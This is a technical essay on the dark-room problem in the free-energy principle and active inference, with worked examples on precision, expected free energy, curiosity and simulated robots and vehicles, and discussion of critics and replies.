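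Friston could reply that nothing lasts long in a room without food, and he does say that creatures which keep their entropy low only briefly have higher average surprise. But this depends on what the average includes. A robot that stands in a corner until its battery dies has very low surprise for several hours, and after that it makes no observations that could raise its average. The average would be higher only if someone fixed a longer period in advance and treated the hours after shutdown as surprising.

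Clark makes a more general version of this objection. To say which robot has the lowest average, one needs a niche, meaning a job to judge the robots on, and a timescale for the average. He can't find anything in the theory that specifies either. Friston answers that the theory does specify the job, which is to minimize free energy over time, "nothing more, and nothing less". He adds that low free energy at every moment gives a low average over a lifetime, and that evolution supplies the prior beliefs that make this possible. Clark is not convinced, because many species share a woodland and, as far as he can see, they are all optimal in Friston's sense for as long as they avoid fatal states.

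For animals, survival fills much of this gap, since an animal that dies young leaves few descendants whatever its average surprise was. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims 2017) explains why the theory needs evolution here. Animals that share an environment can all learn from it that two solid objects never occupy the same space, but they can't learn from it the expectations peculiar to their own species, such as the beetle's expectation of darkness. Sims thinks Friston's school can account for these by treating natural selection as inference too, with each generation updating the assumptions built into the species' bodies and genes.

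Friston's answer that selection or a designer picks the model is correct for machines, but it makes self-preservation depend on what buyers will pay for, because manufacturers copy whatever sells. If owners don't mind carrying a robot vacuum cleaner back to its charger, one that cleans well but regularly runs out of power under the sofa may outsell one that stops early to recharge. A mining company that loses an expensive rover whenever a battery dies will want a rover that turns back in time. Selection has fitted both machines to their surroundings, but only the rover preserves itself.

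### Is the reply trivial?

The appeal to evolved expectations raises a difficulty even when applied to animals. Sims argues that the dark-room problem is a cluster of three problems, and that the usual answer to each tends to produce the next. In what he calls the negative problem, an agent that minimizes surprise ought to avoid all stimulation. Making surprise relative to a model deals with this problem.

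The reply also creates the positive problem, which is that the agent should do only what is usual for it, and so should not play, explore or seize an unusual opportunity. Sims quotes Gershman and Daw, who asked in 2012 whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because being rich would be so improbable. Sims suggests that she also expects, at a deeper level, to keep herself fed and acquire resources, and that the ticket fits this expectation. The triviality problem arises because theorists who can freely add deeper expectations can make the theory fit anything she does with the ticket.

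Friston says the tautology is deliberate and is the same one found in natural selection: I am here because I have adaptive fitness, and I have adaptive fitness because I am here. When Clark later presses him on it, he answers "Yes and no". He grants the truism that agents which frequent unsurprising states are often in those states, but he thinks the principle also explains how they manage it, because an agent that works with a bound on surprise has to perform some kind of perceptual inference. Thornton replies that if reducing surprise is what makes an agent live longer, how surprise is bounded can't matter to that claim.

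The comparison with fitness helps Friston up to a point. Biologists avoid circularity by measuring traits separately from survival. They can measure finches' beaks, predict which birds will be able to crack the large seeds that remain after a drought, and then count the survivors to see whether they were right. A free-energy theorist can similarly fix the model before observing the behaviour. If a researcher estimates from recordings of a squirrel's past that darkness has a probability of 2 per cent for it, and predicts that it will leave the dark room, the prediction could fail. But a researcher who sees the squirrel leave and then concludes that it must have expected light has not explained why it left.

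The psychologists Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), suspect that the theory usually works in the second way. They are criticizing predictive processing, the family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimize its prediction errors. Friston had written that a dark room is surprising "because we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". Sun and Firestone accept that this gives an agent a reason to leave, but they compare it to a reply by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain all human behaviour by reinforcement. Noam Chomsky had pointed out that people talk to themselves and make music in private, and that children imitate the noises of cars, although nobody rewards them for it. Skinner said that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this is either false, because talking to oneself isn't always rewarding, or so flexible that it fits any behaviour.

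Sun and Firestone argue that appealing to self-prediction leads to the same dilemma. Either people don't predict how long they will linger in rooms, or the theory can explain dancing by a prediction that one won't stay still and charity by a prediction that one will do good deeds. The theory could explain any action this way, and could explain the opposite action equally well.

Two groups replied in the same journal. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that the theory is highly testable. Once a researcher has specified an organism and its niche, including the organism's body, abilities and initial expectations, everything else must follow from the attempt to minimize prediction error in the long run. The theory should then predict how the organism will act and revise its expectations, including when it will act on an expectation instead of giving it up. They cite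 placebo experiments in which researchers change people's confidence that a treatment will relieve their pain, and the relief changes accordingly. They also point out that ordinary explanations can be just as circular, such as saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable.

*Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, replies that the free-energy principle is a framework rather than a testable hypothesis. Researchers test the specific models they build with it, such as ones that predict where people will move their eyes to gain information. The framework's value lies in how many such models it inspires, and the paper accepts that the framework may never explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

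Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, find the appeal to a framework "a little too clever". Reinforcement isn't a falsifiable hypothesis either, but the claim that it accounts for everything people do could be false, and in their view was. Defenders of predictive processing have made equally broad claims. Sun and Firestone also complain that both groups call the theory testable without saying what result should lower anyone's confidence in it. Friston had named such a result in 2012. He said he would look for a better model if a few years passed without neurally plausible accounts of perception, planning and even self-awareness that relied on free-energy minimization alone. He didn't say how many years, or who would judge whether an account was good enough.

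The two replies are also hard to combine. If the principle is only a framework, the success of an eye-movement model supports that model but gives little support to the claim that minimizing surprise keeps animals alive. The philosopher Colin Klein makes a related point in an unpublished letter on the exchange. Klein (2020) argues in *Predictive Processing* that capturing a behaviour mathematically does not show that anyone has found the mechanism that produces it.

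These charges mostly don't apply to programmed agents, because the reply from Van de Cruys and colleagues works for them almost without qualification. An engineer who has read MIN3's model can predict that it will go to the tartan flag, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

But this reply builds the requirements of survival into the model. Van de Cruys and colleagues want to specify at the start, among other things, expectations about the states an organism should inhabit, "given their viability conditions". If the organism then stays alive, that may confirm that it can pursue those expectations successfully, but it can't show that an agent would acquire them merely by minimizing surprise.

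Building viability into the model doesn't solve the dark-room problem either. Sun and Firestone propose a "Homeostatic Room", which has a thermostat and a drip that keeps the occupant's fluids and salts in balance. It satisfies every bodily expectation, yet few people would want to stay. Defenders can add expectations about seeing friends and going on hikes, but Sun and Firestone object that these are the person's desires under another name. A robot's equivalent of the room is a charging dock in a heated warehouse. If the robot's only strong expectations are about its charge and temperature, it will minimize surprise by staying on the dock, where it may survive for years without doing its work of moving boxes.

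## Predictable hunger: why act instead of revising the prediction

A robot on a charging dock keeps running because the place it finds predictable also supplies power. Friston's reply to the dark-room problem works for a room without food or power only if the agent keeps expecting to have enough, even as the evidence against that expectation grows.

Klein doubts that minimizing prediction error would produce such an agent. In a passage that Sun and Firestone quote, he imagines lying with his eyes shut and finds his hunger easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Suppose that after three days without food, an agent has learned to expect hunger pangs in any given hour with probability 0.99. An hour with pangs then has a surprise of only 0.01 nats, while an hour without them has a surprise of 4.6 nats. The blog post *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) raises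 the same worry about quiet corners where predictions of darkness, silence and lack of food all come true.

Sun and Firestone agree that a hungry person would obviously get up and eat, but they ask why minimizing prediction error should make her do it. The usual explanation of why a thirsty person drinks water is that she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will quench it. Predictive processing replaces both the desire and the belief with a prediction. Clark treats her desire for a glass of water as a prediction that she is drinking it now, which produces errors until she drinks. But the errors would also stop if she predicted that she wasn't going to drink, and changing a prediction may be much easier than finding water.

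### A cold body and two precisions

The main answer from defenders of the theory is that some predictions have too much precision to give way. Suppose an agent has a sensor that reads its body temperature as s, a belief m about what the temperature really is, and a set point p, the temperature its model expects. If the errors follow bell curves and the precisions stay fixed, its free energy is, apart from a constant,

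F = ½[a(s − m)² + b(m − p)²]

Here a is the precision of the sensor and b is that of the prior. Precision is inverse variance, so a sensor with a typical error of one degree has a = 1. A prior that puts body temperature within about a third of a degree of the set point has b = 9, and one that allows for swings of about ten degrees has b = 0.01.

Perception adjusts the belief m to minimize the free energy F. The best m is (as + bp)/(a + b), the average of the sensor reading s and the set point p, weighted by their precisions a and b. Any free energy that remains can fall only if s or p changes. The push to act is the rate at which F falls per degree as s moves towards p, which equals ab/(a + b) × |s − p|.

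Suppose the body is at 30 degrees, the set point is 37, and a = 1. While the agent still believes it is at 37, F is 24.5. With b = 9, the best belief is 36.3, which lowers F only to 22.05 and leaves a push of 6.3. With b = 0.01, the best belief is 30.07, which lowers F to 0.24 and leaves a push of only 0.07, so the agent revises its prediction and does little to warm itself.

The push's effect on the body depends on the body and the room. Suppose each unit of push warms the agent by one degree a minute, while the room cools it by a steady 0.1 degrees a minute.

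| Precision of the sense (a) | Precision of the prior (b) | Belief at 30 °C | Push at 30 °C | Where the body settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 36.3 °C | 6.3 | 36.9 °C |
| 1 | 0.01 | 30.07 °C | 0.07 | 26.9 °C |
| 0.01 | 9 | 36.99 °C | 0.07 | 27.0 °C |

A human at 27 degrees has severe hypothermia. The agent in the last row reaches that temperature even though it strongly expects to be warm, because it gives its sensor almost no weight. The push to act vanishes as the sensor's weight, a, approaches zero, just as it does when the expectation's weight, b, approaches zero.

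At 30 degrees, the agent that survives has about ninety times as much free energy as either of the others. It survives because its model assigns very high free energy to being cold, and it can reduce that free energy only by warming up. Its initial belief about its own temperature, m, is also wrong by more than six degrees. If another part of the agent used m to decide whether to call for help, it would register almost no problem.

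Precision therefore answers part of Klein's objection. It explains how an agent can feel the cold and still not settle for it, but not why the set point stays at 37. If p moved to 30, F would fall to zero, just as it would if the body warmed up. In the first agent, F falls by 6.3 for each degree that s rises or p drops, and a higher b increases both effects equally. The agent warms itself only because its engineer has connected F to a heater and has not let F change the set point.

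The precision of the prior, b, needs the same protection. Under the first agent's model, a reading of 30 degrees has a surprise of 23.0 nats (using probability density, since temperature is continuous). If the agent could set b to minimize that surprise, it would choose about 0.02, which would reduce the surprise to 3.4 nats and the push to 0.14. Warming up to 37 degrees with b still at 9 would reduce the surprise further, to 0.97 nats, but an agent that can't warm itself at once and adjusts b in the meantime will learn to stop trying to warm up.

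### Vehicles that seek light or stand still

An agent that keeps expecting 37 degrees while its body is at 30 has an inaccurate model. In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) investigated the dark-room problem with a simulated agent based on active inference. They think the paradox comes mainly from treating this inaccuracy as a fault, an assumption inherited from traditional cognitive science, which held that agents should encode accurate models of the world.

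Baltieri and Buckley argue in *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019) that a generative model can describe the relations between sensing and moving that matter for behaviour, including the states the agent should bring about. On this view, a body temperature set point of 37 °C is a target rather than a forecast, so being cold gives the agent no reason to revise the set point.

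Baltieri and Buckley's *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017) simulates a round vehicle with two wheels and two light sensors. The vehicle's model contains only four beliefs, one about the brightness at each sensor and one about the speed of each wheel. It doesn't represent the position of the lamp or the vehicle. Its prior is that each wheel turns at a speed equal to the brightness at the sensor on the opposite side. When the lamp is on the left, the right wheel therefore turns faster and the vehicle swings towards the light. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had described a vehicle that behaves like this and called it the "aggressor", because it speeds up as it approaches the lamp.

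The vehicle takes about two seconds to reach the lamp, but its free energy is at its minimum within a tenth of a second. Reaching the lamp is a by-product of minimizing free energy, because the model contains no target brightness and nothing is left to minimize once the wheel speeds match the light.

Whether the vehicle moves depends on precision. A stationary vehicle senses that its wheels are not turning. If it gives that signal a lot of weight, it comes to expect wheels that don't turn, and the error that would have started the motors disappears. To get movement, Baltieri and Buckley had to make the precision of sensed wheel speed much lower than the precision of the prior that links speed to light. When they raised the sensory precision and lowered the prior's, the vehicles stopped moving but still inferred the brightness correctly. Baltieri and Buckley compare this to akinesia, the loss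 of movement in some motor disorders. The behaviour was robust when they reran each version from ten random starting positions with noise added to the precisions.

Changing the prior changes where the vehicle goes. When each wheel is linked to the sensor on its own side, the vehicle becomes a "coward" that drives away from the lamp and slows down once it is far away. Two other versions turn their wheels faster when there is less light. The "lover" drives quickly to the lamp and slows down beside it, while the "explorer" moves slowly near the lamp and speeds up as it leaves. All of these versions minimize free energy equally well.

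These simulations all include a lamp, but the equations also imply what would happen without one. In complete darkness the aggressor's model predicts a wheel speed of zero, so apart from sensor noise it would have no prediction error and would stand still indefinitely. The lover would drive off at full speed. Since the aggressor barely has an accurate world model and would still stay in a dark room, giving up the demand for accuracy can't be enough to solve the problem.

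The agent that ignored its temperature sensor shows that some accuracy is also necessary. Baltieri and Buckley judge a model by whether it lets an agent perform its task, which is a sensible standard for an engineer, but somebody has to choose the task. For these vehicles, the task doesn't include staying in working order, and they have no battery that could run down.

### The hunger striker

Sun and Firestone consider whether some predictions might be immune to all evidence. "I won't die of thirst" is too vague to guide action. "I drink water when I'm thirsty" would work, because a thirsty person who couldn't revise it would have to drink. But Klein had pointed out that people go without water when it is unsafe, during a religious fast or on hunger strike, and they seem to do so by revising this prediction. One could add exceptions for these cases, but nobody has innate knowledge of fasting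 rituals, so it is unclear how the exceptions could get into a prediction that experience can't change. With enough exceptions, the prediction would also become a description of whatever people happen to do.

Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that predictions resist evidence to different degrees, depending on their precision. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, such as the expectation of adequate blood sugar, which persists through a famine and keeps a person looking for food. Other predictions gain precision through repetition, as habits do, or from parents and peers. Their order of priority can change, as when a hunger striker's political expectation temporarily has higher precision than bodily signals. Precision can also fall. When a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths finds that she isn't, she gives up the prediction, which stops working like a goal and becomes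 an ordinary belief.

This explanation handles the hunger striker better than an appeal to unrevisable predictions does. She can stay hungry, and keep registering the hunger as an error, while another prediction controls what she does. But the explanation needs evidence about precision that is independent of the behaviour. The placebo researchers could alter people's confidence directly, whereas Van de Cruys and colleagues cite nothing comparable for hunger strikers.

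The answer also weakens the claim that self-preservation holds by definition. If a hunger striker's political expectation can outweigh her hunger until she dies, she may have been reducing her most precise prediction errors the whole time. Similarly, a delivery robot could drive until its battery was flat because its designer gave the expectation of punctual delivery a higher precision than the expectation of a charged battery.

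Van de Cruys and colleagues think that another feature of the theory largely explains why people act instead of updating their predictions. Precise predictions about the position and movement of one's own body have a special power to set off action. A person predicts the sensation of her arm lifting a glass, and her muscles move the arm until the sensation arrives. The wheeled vehicle works in much the same way. This explains how a prediction can move a limb, but not why a thirsty person predicts the sensation of lifting a glass when she could just as well predict that of lying still. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that expectations about when to act and when to update are themselves part of the generative model. That answer is complete for a programmed agent, because the engineer puts those expectations there, but it leaves open where an animal's expectations came from.

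### Whether optimism needs desire

Van de Cruys and colleagues call their general view controlled optimism. An agent has to expect good outcomes with more confidence than the evidence warrants, because trying is often the only way to find out whether it can achieve something. When planning, it assumes the outcome will happen and works out which actions would make it most likely. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite a finding that clinical depression seems to go with greater realism and less motivation. This fits their view, but the correlation doesn't show that imprecise predictions cause the loss of motivation.

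The three cold agents fit the view fairly well. The realist believes it is at 30.07 degrees and freezes. The moderate optimist believes it is at 36.3 and recovers. But the most optimistic agent, which believes it is at 36.99, also freezes, which is presumably why the optimism has to be controlled. Van de Cruys and colleagues say predictions have to stay realistic, because someone who expects too much is soon disappointed and loses confidence in later predictions.

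Optimism about the body also gives nobody a reason to leave the Homeostatic Room, which already meets every bodily need. In the formula, the push is zero when s equals p, whatever the precisions are. Greater precision would only make the occupant return faster if someone removed her. To leave, she would need precise predictions about something other than her body.

Sun and Firestone argue that such predictions are really desires, and their argument depends on what optimism means. To be optimistic is roughly to predict that what one wants will happen, so nobody can say which predictions are optimistic without knowing what the person wants. An optimistic ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation, while another optimist would predict a feast with friends. In their view, evolution cannot determine which predictions count as optimistic either, because the ascetic has gone against the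 drives that evolution gave her.

Van de Cruys and colleagues deny that desires and predictions are essentially different. They define a goal as a prediction with enough precision to drive action. This removes the circularity, since one can identify the predictions that drive action without first asking what the agent wants, but it doesn't remove the desire. In the temperature formula, p specifies what the agent is to achieve and b specifies how much that matters relative to the evidence. An engineer has to supply both numbers, just as she would have to supply a goal and its importance under any other theory.

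Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, already distinguish hard goals from soft goals by how strongly an agent prefers them. They write that how to specify preferences has had "hardly any attention", and they compare four agents navigating a simple grid. Two agents had hard goals and two had soft ones, and one agent in each pair also had intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the environment. A robot with closely spaced goals leading to its charger might therefore be efficient on an ordinary day but badly prepared for a day when something blocks the usual route.

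### Predictions that people hope are false

If predictions drive action, pessimistic predictions should too. Sun and Firestone imagine someone who is going out for the evening and predicts, from experience, that she will drink too much. She brings less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. But under the theory, each drink she refuses should increase her prediction error, and she should reduce it by drinking. Her friends now also expect her to get drunk, so they should encourage her. Similarly, a person who expects a stock-market crash should help cause it, and a voter who expects her candidate to lose should canvass for the opponent.

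On this account, only precise predictions about one's own bodily movements set off action. This explains the crash and election examples, because someone can be almost certain that the market will fall without precisely predicting what her own hands will do.

It works less well for the drinker, because her forecast is about her own movements. Sun and Firestone consider two ways to defend the theory. She might be wrong about what she predicts, but that would require her to be implausibly ignorant about herself. Or her real prediction might be that she will either drink too much or find a way to prevent it. Then the theory needs to explain why she acts to prevent it when she thinks she is more likely to drink too much.

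A single measure of precision can't solve this. The drinker is confident that she will get drunk but doesn't want to. If precision represents confidence, her forecast is highly precise and should drive her behaviour. If precision represents how much she wants the outcome, it can't also represent how sure she is. The theory could separate predictions to fulfil from predictions merely to expect, but that is the distinction between desires and beliefs that it was meant to replace.

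An engineer who took the merger of forecast and preference literally could build a dangerous machine. Suppose a delivery robot should return with 60 per cent of its charge, but past trips lead it to forecast that it will return from today's route with none. The robot combines the two into one prior, and the forecast is nine times as precise as the preference, so the prior peaks at 6 per cent. If the robot reaches the depot with 40 per cent left, it can correct the error by driving around the car park until the battery is nearly empty. The remedy is to store the robot's forecasts separately from its preferences.

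A separate forecast would also let an agent act in time. Klein points out that survival problems are often urgent and that error correction can be slow. He imagines a person who opens her front door and finds an elephant in the living room. If the error signal indicates only that her brain guessed wrong, the brain has to try one guess after another. If the signal contains enough detail to identify the elephant at once, the brain might as well have sent a signal representing the elephant in the first place. He grants that error correction sometimes works very well, as in motor control, but he cites an old argument from cybernetics that animals evolved pre-emptive control to overcome its limits.

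The best of the cold agents has to get cold before it does anything, because it warms itself by 0.9 degrees a minute for every degree it is below its set point. If someone opens a window and the agent begins to lose 4.5 degrees a minute, its temperature will fall to 32 degrees before the warming matches the loss. An agent that saw the snow outside could put on a coat first, but it would have to compare how warm it expected to be with and without the coat before its sensors registered any cold.

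## Choosing between two rooms with expected free energy

An agent that puts on a coat before it gets cold has to compare futures it hasn't observed. In active inference, it compares them using expected free energy, which it calculates from its own predictions for each possible course of action, or policy. Part of this score rewards the agent for finding things out, and some defenders of the theory think this reward is why an agent would leave the dark room.

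### The terms of the score

Expected free energy is risk plus ambiguity minus information gain. For a policy π,

G(π) = KL[q(o|π) || p*(o)] + E[H(o|s)] − E[KL[q(θ|o,s) || q(θ)]]

Here q(o|π) is the agent's forecast of outcomes o under policy π, p*(o) is its prior preferences, s is the hidden state, and θ is the set of model parameters, such as how often an action works. E is an average over the agent's predictions.

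**Risk** is the divergence of the forecast from the preferences. It is zero when the agent expects exactly the mix of outcomes it prefers. Torresan and colleagues measure risk over hidden states instead of outcomes, which makes no difference when the agent can see its state directly.

**Ambiguity** is how uncertain the agent would be, on average, about its observation if it knew the state. A fuel gauge that is always right has an ambiguity of zero, and one that wrongly shows "full" or "empty" one time in ten has an ambiguity of 0.33 nats. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, imagine an agent in an arena where strong winds disturb its sensor. An agent that seeks information prefers the calm part, because readings taken in the wind give it little information, whereas one that sought uncertainty for its own sake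 would head for the windiest part.

**Information gain** here is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about its model. The minus sign means the agent prefers policies from which it expects to learn. Torresan and colleagues count two kinds of information gain, about which observations each state produces and about how actions change the state.

Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, split the same score differently, as the average surprise of future outcomes relative to the preferences, minus the expected information about hidden states, minus the expected information about parameters.

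The agent adds up G for each policy over every time step to its planning horizon. It then gives each policy a prior probability proportional to e^(−G), so a policy whose total is one nat lower is 2.7 times as probable. The agents of Torresan and colleagues also lower the probability of policies that fit badly with what they have observed so far. They then take the action with the highest total probability across the policies that include it at that step. Many other agents draw an action at random according to these probabilities.

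### Two rooms

In this hypothetical example, an agent sits in a dark room. If it stays for the next hour, it will certainly be hungry. If it goes next door, it will be fed with probability 0.7 and hungry with probability 0.3. It can always tell whether it is hungry, so ambiguity is zero. For now it also knows these odds, so it has nothing to learn about its model.

An agent using expected free energy compares the risks of staying and leaving. Suppose its preferences are 0.9 for "fed" and 0.1 for "hungry". The risk of staying is then −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats, and the risk of leaving is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.15 nats, so the agent gives leaving a probability of 0.90. If the agent only wanted predictable outcomes, it would compare their entropies, which are 0 nats for staying and 0.61 nats for leaving, and it would stay.

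With preferences of 0.02 for "fed" and 0.98 for "hungry", the risk is 0.02 for staying and 2.13 for leaving, so the agent stays. Its forecasts and planning method are unchanged. The formula works with either set of preferences, and an agent could acquire the second set by learning to prefer whatever usually happened to it. An engineer can also include being switched off among the outcomes and score it in the same way.

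The agent switches from leaving to staying when its preference for "hungry" rises above about 0.71. This threshold is above one half because risk measures how closely the forecast matches the whole preferred distribution. If an agent prefers to be hungry 60 per cent of the time, a forecast of 30 per cent hunger matches that preference better than a forecast of 100 per cent.

### Adding curiosity

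Seth and colleagues argue that an agent will leave the dark room because it has to minimize prediction error over a long period. It can do this better if it understands its surroundings, so it should accept more error at first to learn about them. On their view, the information term in expected free energy gives the agent this curiosity.

Sun and Firestone object that nobody has said how long the period is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, and a theorist free to choose could accommodate almost any behaviour. They also give examples of behaviour that better predictions don't seem to explain. People replay a favourite song they know well, and a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip although she has little time left to use anything she learns.

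To measure the effect of curiosity, suppose the agent no longer knows the odds of finding food next door. It thinks the chance is either 0.95 or 0.45, with equal probability. The average is still 0.7, so the risks don't change, but a visit is now informative. If the agent is fed, the probability it assigns to the 0.95 chance rises from 0.5 to 0.68, and if it goes hungry, that probability falls to 0.08. On average a visit yields 0.17 nats of information, which the agent subtracts from the score for leaving.

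| Preference for "hungry" | Score for staying (nats) | Score for leaving, odds known (nats) | Score for leaving, odds unknown (nats) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.15 | −0.01 | Leaves in both cases |
| 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.23 | Leaves only if the odds are unknown |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.13 | 1.97 | Stays in both cases |

Curiosity therefore raises the threshold preference for "hungry", above which the agent stays, only from about 0.71 to 0.75. If the food were either always there or never there, one visit would settle the question, and curiosity would raise the threshold to 0.85, but an agent with a preference of 0.98 would still stay.

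The bonus also vanishes once the agent knows how likely food is. The agent in the middle row goes next door out of curiosity and learns this probability after enough visits. If it is 0.95, leaving has a risk of 1.06 nats and staying has a risk of 0.31, so the agent returns to the dark room and stays there.

A longer horizon doesn't necessarily help. The agent can learn at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats about which of two equally likely odds is correct, however often it goes next door, whereas the difference in risk counts again on every visit. Suppose the agent in the middle row must choose between ten visits and ten hours in the dark. The ten visits carry 0.85 nats more risk and yield at most 0.69 nats of information, so it stays in the dark, although it would have left for a single visit. A planner that could go out once and then decide might do better. Sun and Firestone are right to ask for a horizon,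 because the choice depends on it, and in a programmed agent the engineer sets it.

The formula also fits Seth and colleagues' explanation less well than it seems to. They say curiosity is worthwhile because it reduces error later, but the agent subtracts the full 0.17 nats even if this is its last hour and it can never use what it learns. The agent therefore values information for its own sake, which would help to explain the terminally ill patient's trip.

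### An agent that prefers to predict correctly

An agent can also end up in the dark room because its designers train it to predict well. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns without external rewards. Its world model is a graph in which points represent situations and arrows represent what each action leads to. When the agent correctly predicts a series of observations, it strengthens the arrows that produced the predictions.

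Pazem and colleagues wanted preferences that would make the agent explore and improve its model before it received a task. For this "wandering" phase, they let it prefer whatever transitions were probable under its model, regardless of the action. Expected free energy then simplifies to the divergence between what the agent expects after a particular action and what it expects when it doesn't know which action it will take. This divergence measures how much information the action provides about the next state. An agent that minimizes it therefore picks the least informative actions and stays where it can predict everything. Pazem and colleagues recognize this as the dark-room problem.

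They avoid it by changing a scaling parameter that multiplies expected free energy before the agent converts it into action probabilities. The parameter is normally negative, so actions with low expected free energy get high probabilities. For the wandering phase they make it positive, and the agent gets out of the dark room by favouring actions with high expected free energy, the quantity that active inference normally minimizes.

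The test used a grid of nine squares with food in one. Each square had one of four smell intensities, so the agent couldn't tell some squares apart by smell alone. At each setting, 30 agents trained for 40,000 episodes of 80 steps, and the measure was how many observations in a row an agent could predict. Agents that moved at random reached about 60. Wandering agents did best with the parameter at +1, and agents that sought the food from the start did best at −3. At the best settings, the average run reached 69.

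At +3, wandering agents managed only 50 steps, perhaps because they explored too greedily to return to known squares often enough. Food-seeking agents at +3 managed 28 steps. With the sign reversed, they had no reason to look for food or unfamiliar squares, and Pazem and colleagues suggest that they stayed in a region they could predict. That explanation is uncertain, because an agent that kept to predictable squares should have had long runs of correct predictions.

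Wandering was slower but seems to have produced better models. The wandering agents needed 28,000 episodes to reach runs of 65 steps, while the food-seekers needed 17,500. When both groups then had to predict the results of random moves, the middle half of the wandering agents managed 36 to 40 steps, and the middle half of the food-seekers managed 25 to 39.

Pazem and colleagues did not simulate a wandering agent with a negative parameter, so their dark-room result comes only from the algebra. None of their agents could starve. The wandering agents' reward doesn't fade as they learn, unlike curiosity about the odds in the next room. If four equally likely actions reliably lead to four different squares, each is worth ln 4 = 1.39 nats however well the agent knows the grid. In the experiment, the wandering agents' expected free energy soon levelled off, whether or not their models had become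 accurate.

### Whether free energy implies curiosity

The reply from curiosity would be stronger if the information term followed from minimizing free energy. If designers add the term themselves, they are giving the agent a taste for novelty, as they might give it a taste for food. Seth, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley wrote that such terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism". But in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), which the reply cites, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley conclude that the term is "present by construction".

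The usual argument for expected free energy is a reductio. Suppose an agent must minimize free energy in everything it does, including its choice of policies. If it didn't expect to choose policies that minimize its future free energy, it would choose others, and so would not be a free-energy minimizer. It must therefore expect to minimize future free energy, and since it doesn't know what it will observe, it has to average over possible observations.

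Millidge and colleagues reply that this doesn't settle which average to use. The most direct choice is to take the ordinary definition of free energy and average it over predicted observations, which gives what they call the free energy of the future. It differs from expected free energy in one place:

Free energy of the future = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p*(o,s)]

Expected free energy = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p*(o,s)]

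The free energy of the future contains the agent's belief after the observation, q(s|o), whereas expected free energy contains its belief before the observation, q(s|π). The average difference between the two is the information gain about the hidden state. Expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus this information gain.

This substitution reverses how the agent values learning. Ordinary free energy penalizes complexity, which stops the agent from revising its beliefs about a past observation more than the evidence requires. For a future observation, the same penalty discourages learning, so an agent that minimizes the free energy of the future pursues its preferences while exploring as little as it can.

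Suppose the agent in the dark room knows the odds of being fed next door and has a preference of 0.6 for "hungry". With exact inference, the free energy of the future equals average surprise relative to the preferences, which is 0.51 nats for staying and 0.79 for leaving, so the agent stays. Expected free energy subtracts the 0.61 nats of information that the agent would gain next door by seeing whether it has been fed. This lowers the score for leaving to 0.18, so the agent leaves even though it expects more surprise there. The agent stays if its preference for "hungry" is above 0.50 under the free energy of the future, or above 0.71 under expected free energy.

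Millidge and colleagues show that the free energy of the future is never less than expected surprise, so lowering it keeps surprise down. Expected free energy is usually below expected surprise, so an agent can lower it while surprise rises. An argument that living things must minimize surprise therefore doesn't show that they must minimize expected free energy.

Da Costa and colleagues offer another justification. They argue that the most likely actions of a system at steady state with a Markov blanket are those that minimize expected free energy. This relies on conditions that critics of the free-energy principle dispute. Other researchers treat the score as a design choice. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) describes it as "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior". *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025)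 distinguishes the standard definition of expected free energy from the expected value of variational free energy.

Millidge and colleagues propose minimizing the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. This divergence contains the same reward for information about hidden states as expected free energy. It also becomes ordinary free energy once an observation arrives, so perception and planning can share an objective. The agent keeps an accurate model for forecasting and a biased one for its goals, which avoids the confusion that made a delivery robot drain its battery. Unlike expected free energy, the divergence doesn't penalize ambiguity, so the agent has less reason to avoid places where its sensors work badly. In the two rooms, where ambiguity is zero, the two objectives agree when the odds are known.

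### Models without curiosity

Even an agent that uses the standard score may have no drive to explore. Koudahl and colleagues prove this for linear Gaussian models, which engineers use widely in control systems. In these models, the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state, plus the effect of the control and some noise. A sensor reads the state with bell-curve noise of constant size.

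The proof subtracts the expected information about the hidden state from the average surprise of future outcomes. The surprise equals risk plus the entropy of those outcomes, and the information equals the same entropy minus ambiguity, so the entropy cancels and leaves risk plus ambiguity. In a linear Gaussian model, ambiguity depends only on the sensor noise. If a robot on a track has a position sensor with a standard error of one metre everywhere, the ambiguity is always 1.42 nats, so this term can't favour one policy over another. The agent then only tries to make its forecast match its preferences, which engineers call KL control.

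Koudahl and colleagues confirmed in simulations that such agents didn't explore. Their proof assumes that the agent already knows how its world works, so it doesn't rule out a bonus for learning the model's parameters. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that the drive to explore also returns when the noise depends on the robot's position. If the variance is 1 + x² at x metres from the middle of the track, ambiguity rises from 1.42 nats in the middle to 2.57 at three metres, so the robot has a reason to move toward the middle, where its readings are less noisy. An agent's drive to explore can therefore depend on how its engineer models sensor noise.

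### Recent work on planning as inference

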